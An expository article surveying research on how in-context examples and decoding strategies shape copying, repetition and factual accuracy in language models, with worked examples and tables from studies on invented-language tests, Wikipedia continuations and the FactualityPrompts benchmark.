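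GPT-2 is a base model from 2019, and newer models can do the SNLI task. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave almost the same instructions to four instruction-tuned models, with a temperature of 0.75 and a top-p of 0.9. They checked 300 sentences from each model and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's and 92.7% of those by human workers. The lowest rate of agreement was 77.0%, for Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4 got at least 83% of its sets of three entirely right, compared with 0.4% for GPT-2.

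Llama 2 reused words from the prompt's example of a possibly true sentence. "Someone" and "catch" were typical of the sentences it wrote for that category. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in its false sentences, but that phrase was not in the prompt, so the repetition comes from training rather than copying.

### Copying an answer from the examples

Copying is easier to measure when the answer is a single word or number. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024), a prompt might be "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →". The numbers count vowels, so the correct answer is 3. Ali and colleagues define a copying error as a wrong answer that appears among the examples' answers, here 2 or 1. They take the model's most probable answer, as greedy decoding would.

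Three small models were tested on changing letters to lower case, forming plurals and forming words ending in "-ing". Most of the errors were copies. The definition of a copy can also include coincidences, since a model that guesses at random when counting vowels will often give a number from the examples. Such coincidences are much less likely with plurals. A model that gives "houses" as the plural of "cat" has almost certainly taken the word from the prompt.

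*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested how strongly the labels in a prompt constrain the answer. Each prompt gave eight labelled descriptions of animals, then an unlabelled description of a dog. When the eight labels were a balanced mix of "cat" and "dog", six base models with up to eight billion parameters ranked "dog" above "cat" between 51% and 86% of the time. When all eight labels were "cat", none did so more than 12% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight.

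This may be a reasonable inference, because eight identical answers are some evidence that the answer never changes. Liu therefore replaced the labels with nonsense. When every label was "foo", the models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, those five together received between 42% and 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Greedy decoding would then never choose "dog", and unrestricted sampling would choose it less than once in 500 draws on average. The result shows that a model can favour the words in the prompt even when there is no single word to copy, though it is debatable whether "dog" is the right answer, since a person might also reply with one of the nonsense words.

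### A test with made-up words

In ordinary tasks a copied answer may also be correct, so accuracy does not reveal how the model arrived at it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and following the rules give different answers. Each prompt sets out a small invented language:

| Phrase | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
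| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

"Big" adds "-or" and "many" adds "-nak", so the correct form is wug-or-nak. The closest example, as Yang and colleagues define it, is "big one zud". A model that copies the endings from that example writes wug-or-um. The words and endings change from prompt to prompt, so the model cannot reproduce the answer from its training text.

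If $p_c$ is the model's probability for the copied form and $p_r$ its probability for the correct one, then

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}.$$

P(copy) compares only the copied form and the correct one. If their probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, P(copy) is 0.6, but 95% of sampled answers would be something else.

Yang and colleagues tested 17 models on 320 prompts each. Six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three fell in between. The table shows five of the models and what they wrote when they had to produce the word themselves. Many answers stopped after one ending, such as "wug-or". The rows do not add up to 100% because the table leaves out other wrong forms.

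| Model | P(copy) | Wrote the copied form | Wrote the correct form | Stopped after one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 13% | 1% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 47% | 3% | 33% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 3% | 1% | 83% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 1% | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0% | 93% | 4% |

Size does not explain the split. Pythia 12B copied, while Qwen3 1.7B, with a seventh as many parameters, favoured the correct form. Larger models copied less in some families, such as Qwen3, where P(copy) fell from 0.50 at 0.6 billion parameters to almost zero at 8 billion. But all five Pythia models were in the copying group.

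To test whether the closest example caused the copying, Yang and colleagues deleted it from the prompt. With the example, Pythia 2.8B gave the copied form about seven times the probability of the correct one. Without it, the correct form was about four times as probable as the copied one. Deleting two unrelated lines had almost no effect. The prompt defined "big" and "many" in both cases, but the example influenced the model more than the definitions did.

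Training gradually changed which part of the prompt mattered most. Yang and colleagues tested published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, hiding one part of the prompt at a time from the step that produces the answer. After 336 billion tokens of training, hiding the ending in the closest example still had a larger effect than hiding the word "many", but by 630 billion the reverse was true. The model began to choose the correct form from four candidates more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, but it did not write the form unaided on 15% of prompts until about 3.6 trillion.

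The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2 7B took to make this switch, which may partly explain why they copy. However, more training does not always stop the copying. OLMoE, from the same laboratory as OLMo-2, still favoured the copied form after 5 trillion tokens.

Progress can also be unsteady. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that does the subtraction answers 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on such problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. They compared the probabilities of the two answers directly, so the decoding strategy did not cause the drop. The larger models followed the pattern less often than the smaller ones, but they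 also switched back and forth.

### Why suppressing the copy is not enough

If an example lowers the probability of the right answer, weakening the parts of the model that copy might raise it again. Yang and colleagues tried this with SmolLM2-360M, a small model from Hugging Face. They chose the ten attention heads that contributed most to the copied form and trained the model with a penalty whenever those heads attended to the closest example's ending. Attention to that ending fell from about a third to less than 1%. P(copy) was then about 0.56, close to even, but the model never wrote the correct form.

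P(copy) can fall without the answers getting much better. Suppose the copied form has a probability of 0.30, the correct form 0.02, and other text 0.68. P(copy) is then 0.94 (0.30/0.32). If the copied form became impossible and the rest kept their proportions, P(copy) would drop to zero, but the probability of the correct form would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.03.

A further experiment indicates that the copying models represented part of the question but could not build the answer. Yang and colleagues ran each model on a second prompt that asked for the other value, for example "one" instead of "many". They then transferred the model's internal representation of that word into the first run and continued with greedy decoding. The Pythia models produced the new target combination 59% to 69% of the time when it already appeared in the prompt, but at most 8% of the time when they had never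 seen it. Qwen3 8B produced the unseen combination 91% of the time.

Ali and colleagues had more success with suppression. They used the vowel-counting task to find neurons that raised the probability of the examples' answers relative to the correct one. They then disabled between 1% and 10% of the neurons in one layer, choosing the layer and the percentage that gave the best vowel counts. Finally, they tested the altered models on 18 other tasks. These are some of the results for GPT2-Small:

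| Task | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a letter to upper case | 1 | 24% | 53% |
| Change a letter to upper case | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Give the next letter | 2 | 17% | 55% |
| Name a country's capital | 1 | 11% | 11% |
| Name a country's capital | 4 | 25% | 25% |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised the one-example upper-case score only to 34%, so the choice of neurons mattered. Accuracy also rose on most tasks in the other models, though it occasionally fell slightly.

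The two results are compatible if suppression helps only when the model can already produce the right answer. GPT2-Small could change letters to upper case perfectly after four examples, so with one example, copying probably kept it from giving the right answer. It did not know most of the capital cities, and disabling neurons could not add that knowledge. SmolLM2-360M likewise could not build the missing word, so it had no correct answer to give in place of the copy.

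Even when the right answer is available inside the model, it can be hard to recover. Liu examined the layers of Llama 3.2 1B on the prompts where every label was "cat". Partway through the model, "dog" ranked above "cat" almost every time, but later layers reversed the order. In Pythia 1B, Liu disabled the two attention heads that most promoted the copied label, but this did not bring "dog" back. The copying seems to depend on many heads.

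### Training that changes the answer

Models did learn to build the missing word when trained on suitable text. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B on a further billion tokens, 3% of which came from artificial documents. Each document defined the endings of an invented language, asked for particular forms and gave the answers. The test used different words and endings.

| Continued training | P(copy) | Wrote the correct form |
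|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| With real passages that define a term and use it later | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| With 3% artificial documents | 0.006 | 99.4% |

P(copy) was already close to zero after 50 million tokens, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Real passages with definitions made no difference, which suggests that the model has to practise answering a question from a definition. The practice does not have to involve missing combinations, since documents in which every requested combination already appeared with another word worked about as well in the smaller SmolLM2-360M.

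The model improved on versions of the test that used codes or Quechua nouns, but not on five other tests of combining rules. Yang and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises made from real documents, where answering a question depended on a label or rule defined in a passage. The model then got much better at sorting text into categories with made-up names, by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset of questions, but no better at the made-up words.

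*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain examples led to more blind copying when all the examples were similar to the new item than when similar and random examples were mixed. A plausible reason is that the answer to a very similar example is often nearly right, so training rewards copying it.

### What the decoding strategy adds

Suppose a model has written "wug-or-" and gives the copied ending "um" a probability of 0.6 and the correct ending "nak" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding copies every time, while unrestricted sampling and top-p sampling at 0.9 both copy 60% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, greedy decoding never copies, but both sampling methods still copy 40% of the time.

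| Probability of the copied ending | Greedy decoding copies | Top-p at 0.9 copies | Unrestricted sampling copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Greedy decoding therefore turns a slight preference into certainty, whether that preference is for the copy or the right answer. With two possible endings, switching between greedy decoding and unrestricted sampling can change the rate of copying by up to 50 percentage points, but the difference is large only where the probabilities are nearly even. For a model like Qwen3 8B, which almost always favours the correct form, greedy decoding is the safer choice.

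The average P(copy) doesn't determine how often greedy decoding will copy. With an average of 0.60, greedy decoding always copies if the copied ending has a probability of 0.60 on every prompt. If that ending instead has a probability of 1 on 60% of prompts and 0 on the rest, greedy decoding and sampling both copy 60% of the time.

The tendency to copy comes mainly from the model's probabilities, because training can almost remove it and it appears under random sampling as well as greedy decoding. The decoding strategy affects how often the model outputs a copy. Avoiding the copy helps only if the right answer is a likely alternative. Pythia 12B wrote the copied form on 47% of prompts and the correct one on 3%, so half of its answers were neither.

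## Continuing Wikipedia entries: verified facts against repetition

Copied forms were wrong by design in the invented-language test, but when a model continues an encyclopedia entry, a copied or repeated sentence is often true. A text can therefore score well for accuracy and give the reader almost no information. Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) measured both accuracy and repetition in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, an early study of base models from GPT-2's generation.

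### Checking five sentences against Wikipedia

Each prompt consisted of a Wikipedia page's title and first sentence. Massarelli and colleagues used the 1,000 most visited pages of 2017 for the test and those of 2018 to choose the settings for each strategy, with no overlap between the two sets. They chose popular pages because ordinary web text was likely to cover the same subjects. With randomly chosen pages, Wikipedia supported a smaller share of the generated sentences.

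The main model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 16 billion words of news. It generated 256 tokens after each prompt, but only the first five sentences were evaluated. Software replaced pronouns with names, so a sentence beginning "She married" made sense on its own. An automatic fact checker then searched Wikipedia for relevant sentences and labelled each generated sentence as supported, refuted or undecided. Sentences of more than 50 tokens were treated as undecided because they often make several claims.

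The training text for this task was news rather than Wikipedia. In trials with a 124-million-parameter model, training on Wikipedia gave the lowest perplexity but few distinct supported sentences under any decoding strategy. The model tended to write long lists of names, imitating Wikipedia's own lists, and the checker could not assess them.

### Four scores

For one prompt, let $S$ be the number of supported sentences among the five and $V$ the number that the checker could decide either way, supported or refuted. The two plain scores are

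$$\text{supported per generated} = \frac{S}{5}, \qquad \text{supported per verified} = \frac{S}{V},$$

and Massarelli and colleagues average each over all prompts. The first works like recall, since it rises with the number of true statements. The second works like precision: it ignores undecided sentences and gives the share of the remainder that is true.

The unique versions of the scores count repeated sentences once. Two sentences count as repeats if they have the same label and the checker relied on the same evidence for both. If $S_u$ and $V_u$ are the counts after removing repeats, the scores become $S_u/5$ and $S_u/V_u$.

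Suppose two strategies continue an entry on the physicist Marie Curie as follows.

| Sentence | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was born in Warsaw. (true) | She was born in Warsaw. (true) |
| 2 | She was born in Warsaw. (true) | She won two Nobel Prizes. (true) |
| 3 | She was born in Warsaw. (true) | She died in 1954. (false) |
| 4 | She was born in Warsaw. (true) | Her neighbours found her shy. (undecided) |
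| 5 | She died in 1954. (false) | She disliked early mornings. (undecided) |

The scores point in opposite directions:

| Score | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Supported per generated | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Supported per verified | 4/5 = 80% | 2/3 ≈ 67% |
| Unique supported per generated | 1/5 = 20% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Unique supported per unique verified | 1/2 = 50% | 2/3 ≈ 67% |

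Greedy decoding has higher plain scores and lower unique scores than top-p sampling on both measures, for the same two texts. Removing repeats doesn't always lower a score. If the greedy text had contained the false sentence four times and the true one once, removing repeats would have raised its precision from 20% to 50%.

The unique scores also have two weaknesses. Wikipedia's first sentence on Princess Margaret gives her dates of birth and death and names her parents. If a model wrote one sentence about her birth and another about her father, the checker might rely on that Wikipedia sentence for both, so they would count as one. The second weakness is that the scores compare generated sentences only with each other, so the first copy of the prompt sentence counts as a unique supported sentence even though it tells the reader nothing new.

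### What the automatic checker found

| Text | Distinct four-token sequences | Supported per generated | Supported per verified | Unique supported per generated | Unique supported per unique verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 222 | 36.56% | 93.03% | 36.56% | 93.03% |
| Greedy decoding | 67 | 19.62% | 78.67% | 12.06% | 77.21% |
| Top-p | 137 | 13.94% | 70.76% | 11.36% | 68.93% |
| Top-k | 144 | 13.02% | 70.15% | 11.06% | 69.39% |
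| Beam search | 60 | 25.50% | 84.49% | 11.88% | 81.59% |

The checker found support for only slightly more than a third of the sentences in real Wikipedia articles, so its figures are useful for comparing decoding strategies but not for estimating how much of the generated text is true.

With repeats counted, beam search scores highest, followed by greedy decoding and then the two sampling methods. Repetition explains most of the difference in how many supported sentences they produce. When each fact counts only once, greedy decoding's lead over top-p in supported sentences falls from 5.7 percentage points to 0.7, and beam search loses more than half of its supported sentences. Removing repeats lowers every strategy's precision by less than three points, which suggests that the model repeated false sentences at nearly the same rate as true ones. Greedy decoding still beats top-p on precision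 by about eight points in these results, unlike in the Marie Curie example.

Massarelli and colleagues suggest that choosing a token at random does the most harm at particular points, such as the middle of a name. They also found that sentences with a higher average token probability were more likely to be supported, which fits beam search's lead.

### Samplers that were nearly greedy

For each strategy, Massarelli and colleagues chose the setting that gave the small model the most unique supported sentences, which was $p = 0.4$ for top-p and $k = 2$ for top-k. Their figures therefore do not describe top-p sampling as people normally use it.

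Top-p sampling with $p = 0.4$ can differ from greedy decoding only where the most probable token has a probability below 0.4. Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ can pick the second most probable token at any step, though the chance is often small. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, it picks the second about once in a hundred draws.

Even so little randomness broke up most of the repetition. Out of five sentences, the small model wrote an average of 2.4 different ones with greedy decoding, 3.9 with top-p at 0.3 and 4.6 with top-k at 2. Raising $p$ to 0.7 brought the average to 4.9, which left little variety to gain. But larger values of $p$ and $k$ made the text less verifiable. At the usual 0.9 or 0.95, top-p would probably have scored more than eight points below greedy decoding on the automatic precision measure.

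### What people found

Massarelli and colleagues then picked 200 of the test prompts at random and asked people to check the continuations, collecting five judgements for each. The checkers saw text from top-k but not top-p sampling, so top-k with k = 2 has to represent sampling in general.

| Strategy | Sentences that repeat | Supported per generated | Supported per verified | Unique supported per generated | Unique supported per unique verified |
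|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 35.6% | 32.5% | 42.23% | 17.6% | 41.75% |
| Top-k | 16.0% | 27.2% | 41.36% | 20.1% | 41.16% |
| Beam search | 38.7% | 44.6% | 64.62% | 20.1% | 65.1% |

When people judge the sentences instead of the automatic checker, greedy decoding's advantage in precision over top-k shrinks from 8.5 points to 0.9. The checker detected very few of the false sentences, so it made every strategy look far more accurate than it was, greedy decoding most of all. People judged more than half of the greedy sentences they could verify to be false.

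Dividing the first plain score by the second gives a rough idea of what lies behind the near-tie. Of every hundred greedy sentences, people could decide about 77, of which some 32 were true and 44 false. Of every hundred top-k sentences they could decide about 66, with 27 true and 39 false. Greedy decoding thus produced more true sentences and more false ones, while top-k produced more that nobody could settle. (The counts are approximate because the published precision is an average over prompts.)

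Greedy decoding produces a smaller share of unique supported sentences than sampling, at 17.6% against 20.1%. With about 1,000 sentences per strategy, the difference is only 25 sentences and could easily be due to chance. Beam search's lead of more than 22 points in precision is too large to be due to chance. The human results therefore support the claim that beam search was more accurate than sampling, but give almost no support to the same claim about greedy decoding.

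Some of beam search's lead may come from copying the prompt. In one sample, the prompt described Princess Margaret as the younger daughter of King George VI and the only sibling of Queen Elizabeth II, and beam search repeated that sentence many times, including the dates. Massarelli and colleagues chose this sample to illustrate repetition, so it is an extreme case. But every copy is true and fully supported, because the sentence came from Wikipedia. The small model's beam search texts also scored more than twice as high as its greedy ones on a measure of vocabulary shared with the relevant Wikipedia page. Either copying the prompt or recalling more facts from the page would produce such an overlap. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because Massarelli and colleagues do not separately count sentences copied from the prompt.

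### Delayed beam search

If random choices cause errors inside names and dates, a strategy might make those choices elsewhere. Massarelli and colleagues proposed delayed beam search, which draws the first $L$ tokens of each sentence at random and completes the sentence with beam search. The best setting they found was $L = 1$, which draws a single token from the hundred most probable and then completes the sentence using a beam of six partial texts.

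The opening word of a sentence rarely states a fact, but it affects everything after it. In the Princess Margaret sample, the five sentences opened with "She", "It", "After", "She" and "Why". Opening with a different word also makes a repetitive loop less likely.

A cruder remedy for repetition is n-gram blocking, which rules out any token that would complete a sequence of $n$ tokens already in the text. Massarelli and colleagues combined it with beam search and settled on $n = 20$, which allows short phrases to recur but not whole sentences.

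| Measure | Delayed beam search | Beam search with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct four-token sequences | 112 | 92 |
| Supported per verified, automatic | 78.99% | 83.35% |
| Unique supported per generated, automatic | 12.74% | 15.28% |
| Sentences that repeat, according to people | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Supported per verified, according to people | 50.22% | 56.92% |
| Unique supported per generated, according to people | 23.3% | 19.7% |

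Delayed beam search produced nearly twice as many distinct sequences as ordinary beam search. People judged it less precise than ordinary beam search but about eight points more precise than greedy decoding or top-k. Of the five strategies they checked, it produced the most unique supported sentences. It led beam search and top-k by only 3.2 points on this measure, so the ranking at the top is uncertain, but its 5.7-point lead over greedy decoding is more reliable.

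It still produced fluent falsehoods. The continuation about Princess Margaret correctly describes her marriage to the photographer Antony Armstrong-Jones in 1960, but also includes a false claim that she married Peter Townsend after the divorce. In a test with the small model, drawing more tokens at random (a larger $L$) also reduced the number of distinct supported sentences towards the level of top-k sampling, removing the benefit.

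Blocking did best on the automatic count of unique supported sentences, but people rated it slightly below ordinary beam search. The samples suggest this is because the program, when prevented from repeating a true sentence exactly, could write a similar but false one. When it could no longer repeat that Princess Margaret was the "younger daughter" of the king, it wrote that she was the "eldest daughter", and in the next sentence the "eldest child".

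An experiment with school mathematics problems supports the idea that varying the first word can add variety with little loss of accuracy. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct to start its solutions with its 20th-ranked token instead of its top-ranked one. The 20th token was about 50,000 times less probable, yet accuracy fell only from 87.69% to 85.41%, and the solutions varied more than under ordinary sampling. However, the experiment changed one token per answer, not one per sentence. In Gemma 4 31B, an unlikely first token reduced the base model's accuracy more than the instruction-tuned version's, so varying the first word may reduce accuracy more in base models like the one that continued the Wikipedia entries. Factual-nucleus sampling applies similar reasoning to top-p by making the choice of tokens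 less random as a sentence goes on.

### Counting each fact once

Researchers now often split a text into small claims and report the share that a reference supports. FActScore, the best-known such measure, is a form of precision and has the same weakness as the plain scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exploited this weakness in *CORE* by training models to write obvious or repetitive statements. The models scored above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge.

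Their remedy, CORE, filters claims after the text is split and before they are checked. Massarelli and colleagues had treated two sentences as repeats when they shared a label and evidence. CORE instead compares the claims' meanings and never keeps two claims if one follows from the other. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" implies "Michael Collins was a pilot", so CORE keeps at most one of them. It prioritizes the more informative claim and drops those that would be true of almost anyone in a biography, such as that the subject is a person.

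*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) used this filter in a similar task, in which models wrote whole Wikipedia articles from their titles. *TriQua* (2026) reports that counting repeated facts once also brought its score closer to human annotations of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Some of those repeats came from the program that split the text, which can extract the same fact twice from a sentence that states it once.

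Removing repeats still leaves claims that are true but irrelevant. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that VeriScore, a newer measure, gives credit for any supported claim, whether or not it answers the prompt. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every training method that produced long answers.

*VeriFact* (2025) generated all the responses for its factuality benchmark at a temperature of 1 because greedy decoding made some models repeat themselves.

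### The same comparison on newer models

Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, repeated much of the original task with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the first 32 words of Wikipedia articles and had it write up to 256 more tokens. The variety column gives the share of distinct words in the output.

| Strategy | FActScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sampling | 42.83 | 62.96 |
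| Top-p at 0.9 | 47.29 | 56.05 |
| Top-k at 10 | 53.54 | 49.04 |

The order was the same for news articles. As in 2019, narrowing the choice of tokens raised the share of supported claims and reduced variety. Luo and colleagues did not include greedy decoding. The standard FActScore counts repeated claims, so some of the rise could come from repetition. Repetition is a less likely explanation when answers are short, as in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), which reports that accuracy on factual questions fell as temperature rose in every model and dataset tested.

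Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, included greedy decoding when they tested Llama 2 7B Chat on writing biographies. The model's FActScore was 44.74 with greedy decoding, 44.78 with top-p, 44.11 with top-k and 47.80 with beam search, each at its best setting. The human checkers in 2019 also found greedy decoding level with sampling and beam search ahead, but beam search then led by more than twenty points, compared with three here. The chat model also repeated itself much less than the base model. When the base model continued Wikipedia text, greedy decoding and beam search still produced so much repetition that their MAUVE scores were 0.23 and 0.27, against 0.97 for top-p.

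Beam search is accurate, but it took much longer than greedy decoding in Shi and colleagues' tests. Aboulalaâ notes that developers of conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned it by 2026.

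## True and false prompts: the FactualityPrompts experiment

Massarelli and colleagues gave their models only true openings and set top-p at 0.4, which is close to greedy decoding. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) compared greedy decoding with top-p at the more usual 0.9. They also gave their models false sentences to continue, because real prompts sometimes contain mistakes.

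The FactualityPrompts test has 8,000 true prompts and 8,000 false ones, most of them about ten tokens long. The prompts come from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose contributors reworded or altered sentences from Wikipedia. A typical true prompt is "San Francisco was first colonized by Spanish colonists", and a typical false one is "Modern Family is solely a Dutch television sitcom". Five base models, with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters, generated continuations of up to 150 tokens. All five were trained on the same text, so size was the main difference between them.

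### Two measures of a continuation

The evaluation first discards sentences that seem to contain no checkable fact: those with no named entity (a specific item such as a person, place or organisation), those that use "I", "we" or "us", and those that contain a question mark. It then compares the remaining sentences with the Wikipedia page that the FEVER contributors had linked to the prompt.

The named-entity error is the share of names in the generated text that do not appear on that page:

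$$\mathrm{NE_{ER}} = \frac{\text{named entities missing from the page}}{\text{all named entities in the text}}.$$

A partial match is enough, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that follow from the page:

$$\mathrm{Entail_R} = \frac{\text{continuations that the page supports}}{\text{all continuations}}.$$

For this second measure, software selects the two sentences on the page that are most similar to the continuation, and a separate language model checks whether the continuation follows from them. A continuation that the sentences neither support nor contradict counts against the model that wrote it.

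The two measures can give conflicting results. After the false prompt "Michael Jordan was inactive in the 1980s and 90s", the largest model wrote under greedy decoding that the Chicago Bulls were inactive in the 1980s and 90s. Jordan's page mentions the Bulls and both decades, so the sentence has no entity errors, but it is false and the page does not support it. After a true prompt about Jordan's place in the 1992 Olympic "Dream Team", the same model under top-p drifted to other celebrities and wrote "Sophia Loren was an actress from Italy". That is true, but a name missing from Jordan's page would count as an error, so entity error partly measures whether the text stays on its subject.

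*REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which later reused the evaluation code, reports that the code checks only the first sentence after the prompt. A model therefore can't raise its score by repeating a true sentence five times, as it could in the Wikipedia experiment, but it can still gain by repeating a true prompt once. For example, after "Cara Delevingne had a role in a film", greedy decoding produced the same sentence over and over, and the first copy would probably count as supported.

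### Greedy decoding against top-p at 0.9

These are the results for true prompts. The last two columns give the share of continuations that ended in a loop.

| Parameters | Entity error, greedy | Entity error, top-p | Entailment, greedy | Entailment, top-p | Loops, greedy | Loops, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.55% | 63.69% | 8.36% | 0.94% | 59.06% | 0.58% |
| 357 million | 43.04% | 56.70% | 14.25% | 2.01% | 45.18% | 0.55% |
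| 1.3 billion | 39.87% | 52.42% | 12.91% | 2.93% | 33.13% | 0.24% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.06% | 40.59% | 22.80% | 7.07% | 19.41% | 0.11% |
| 530 billion | 20.85% | 33.30% | 31.94% | 11.80% | 15.88% | 0.13% |

Greedy decoding did better than top-p on both measures at every model size. Its advantage in entity error narrowed only slightly with size, from 15 percentage points in the smallest model to 12 in the largest. In the largest model, Wikipedia supported nearly three times as many continuations with greedy decoding as with top-p. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding also beat the 530-billion-parameter model with top-p on both measures.

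The drawback of greedy decoding was repetition. Larger models looped less, but nearly 16% of the largest model's greedy continuations still ended in loops, compared with 59% of the smallest model's. Top-p sampling almost never produced loops.

These gaps are much wider than those Massarelli and colleagues found when people checked their Wikipedia continuations, where greedy decoding and top-k scored almost the same. The sampling was far more random here, which probably explains much of the difference. The scoring also favours text that stays close to the linked page, and a randomly chosen word can easily lead the text away from it.

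Larger models made fewer entity errors with both greedy decoding and top-p sampling. But on TruthfulQA, an earlier test built around popular misconceptions, larger models had tended to be less truthful. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two tests cover different kinds of knowledge. A model trained on more text may get more names and dates right, but may also be more likely to repeat common myths.

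### After a false prompt

False prompts made every model less accurate. The table shows the smallest and largest.

| Model and strategy | Entity error, true prompts | Entity error, false prompts | Entailment, true prompts | Entailment, false prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million, greedy | 48.55% | 54.24% | 8.36% | 6.25% |
| 126 million, top-p | 63.69% | 67.71% | 0.94% | 0.76% |
| 530 billion, greedy | 20.85% | 27.95% | 31.94% | 19.91% |
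| 530 billion, top-p | 33.30% | 40.49% | 11.80% | 7.25% |

With both greedy decoding and top-p sampling, a false prompt raised the largest model's entity error by about seven points and lowered entailment by almost two fifths. Greedy decoding kept its lead over top-p sampling with false prompts. Copying true prompts therefore can't be the whole reason for that lead, since a copy of a false prompt would not count as supported.

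Under top-p, the rise in entity error grew steadily with model size, from four points in the smallest model to seven in the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models understand the prompt better and so imitate its falsehood more closely. The trend is less clear under greedy decoding, where the rise was 5.7 points in the smallest model, between 3.8 and 5.2 in the middle three, and 7.1 in the largest.

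A false prompt can lead a model to add further errors under either decoding method. When the prompt said that *Modern Family*, an American series, was Dutch, the largest model with greedy decoding added that it was the first Dutch series produced in HD and named a Dutch broadcaster. With top-p sampling, the model described a stereotypical Dutch family.

### The cancer prompt

The false prompt "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol" led to two very different kinds of error. With greedy decoding, the largest model continued, "Cancer can be prevented by eating too much red meat". It then wrote the same sentence with sugar, fat and processed food in place of red meat. The model copied a template from the prompt instead of the whole sentence. It kept "Cancer can be prevented by" and "too much" and changed the rest.

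Each new sentence is a false generalisation, a fluent general statement that fits a familiar pattern but is untrue. The pattern probably comes from health advice, which often warns against too much red meat, sugar or fat, and from the prompt, whose framing reverses each warning.

Under top-p at 0.9, the model dropped the template and produced statistics. It began with the most common form of liver cancer: "More than 90% of hepatocellular carcinoma is associated with alcohol use". It then wrote that limiting processed meat to 1.5 ounces a day could prevent about 9% of cancers, and that diet was believed to play a role in 7% of cancers. Alcohol and processed meat do raise the risk of cancer, so sampling avoided the prompt's central falsehood, but the figures are unreliable. Viral hepatitis, not alcohol, causes most liver cancer worldwide. A reader may also find an exact percentage more convincing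 than the claim that sugar prevents cancer.

The measures work badly on this pair. The greedy sentences contain no names, so the evaluation's filter would probably discard them as having nothing to check. The top-p sentences contain percentages and quantities, which named-entity software often also picks out, and these would count as errors if they weren't on the page. One pair of texts can't refute an average over thousands of prompts, but that average mostly concerns names, dates and places, and gives little information about false generalisations.

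With greedy decoding, the model did not always continue from a false premise as if it were true. Given a prompt with the false claim that obesity has no connection to endometrial cancer, it first wrote that obesity is a risk factor. In the next sentence it wrote that obesity is not, and it then produced a multiple-choice quiz. Most of the greedy samples that Lee and colleagues print end in loops, compared with 16% in the full test, so the printed samples are probably not typical in that respect.

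### Errors that greedy decoding leaves

Lee and colleagues read the largest model's greedy continuations to see what errors it makes without any random choice. They describe two common kinds but do not give counts.

In a mix-up of names, the model replaces the right name with one of a similar type. For example, it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Both write fiction about young love, so their names tend to appear in similar sentences. In a fabricated fact, the model produces a specific detail with no apparent basis, such as that the actor Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister. Fiction and falsehoods in the training text may contribute to such details.

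Lee and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to wrong associations between things that appear in similar contexts in different parts of the training text. These are ranking errors, like Dar es Salaam in the capital-city example.

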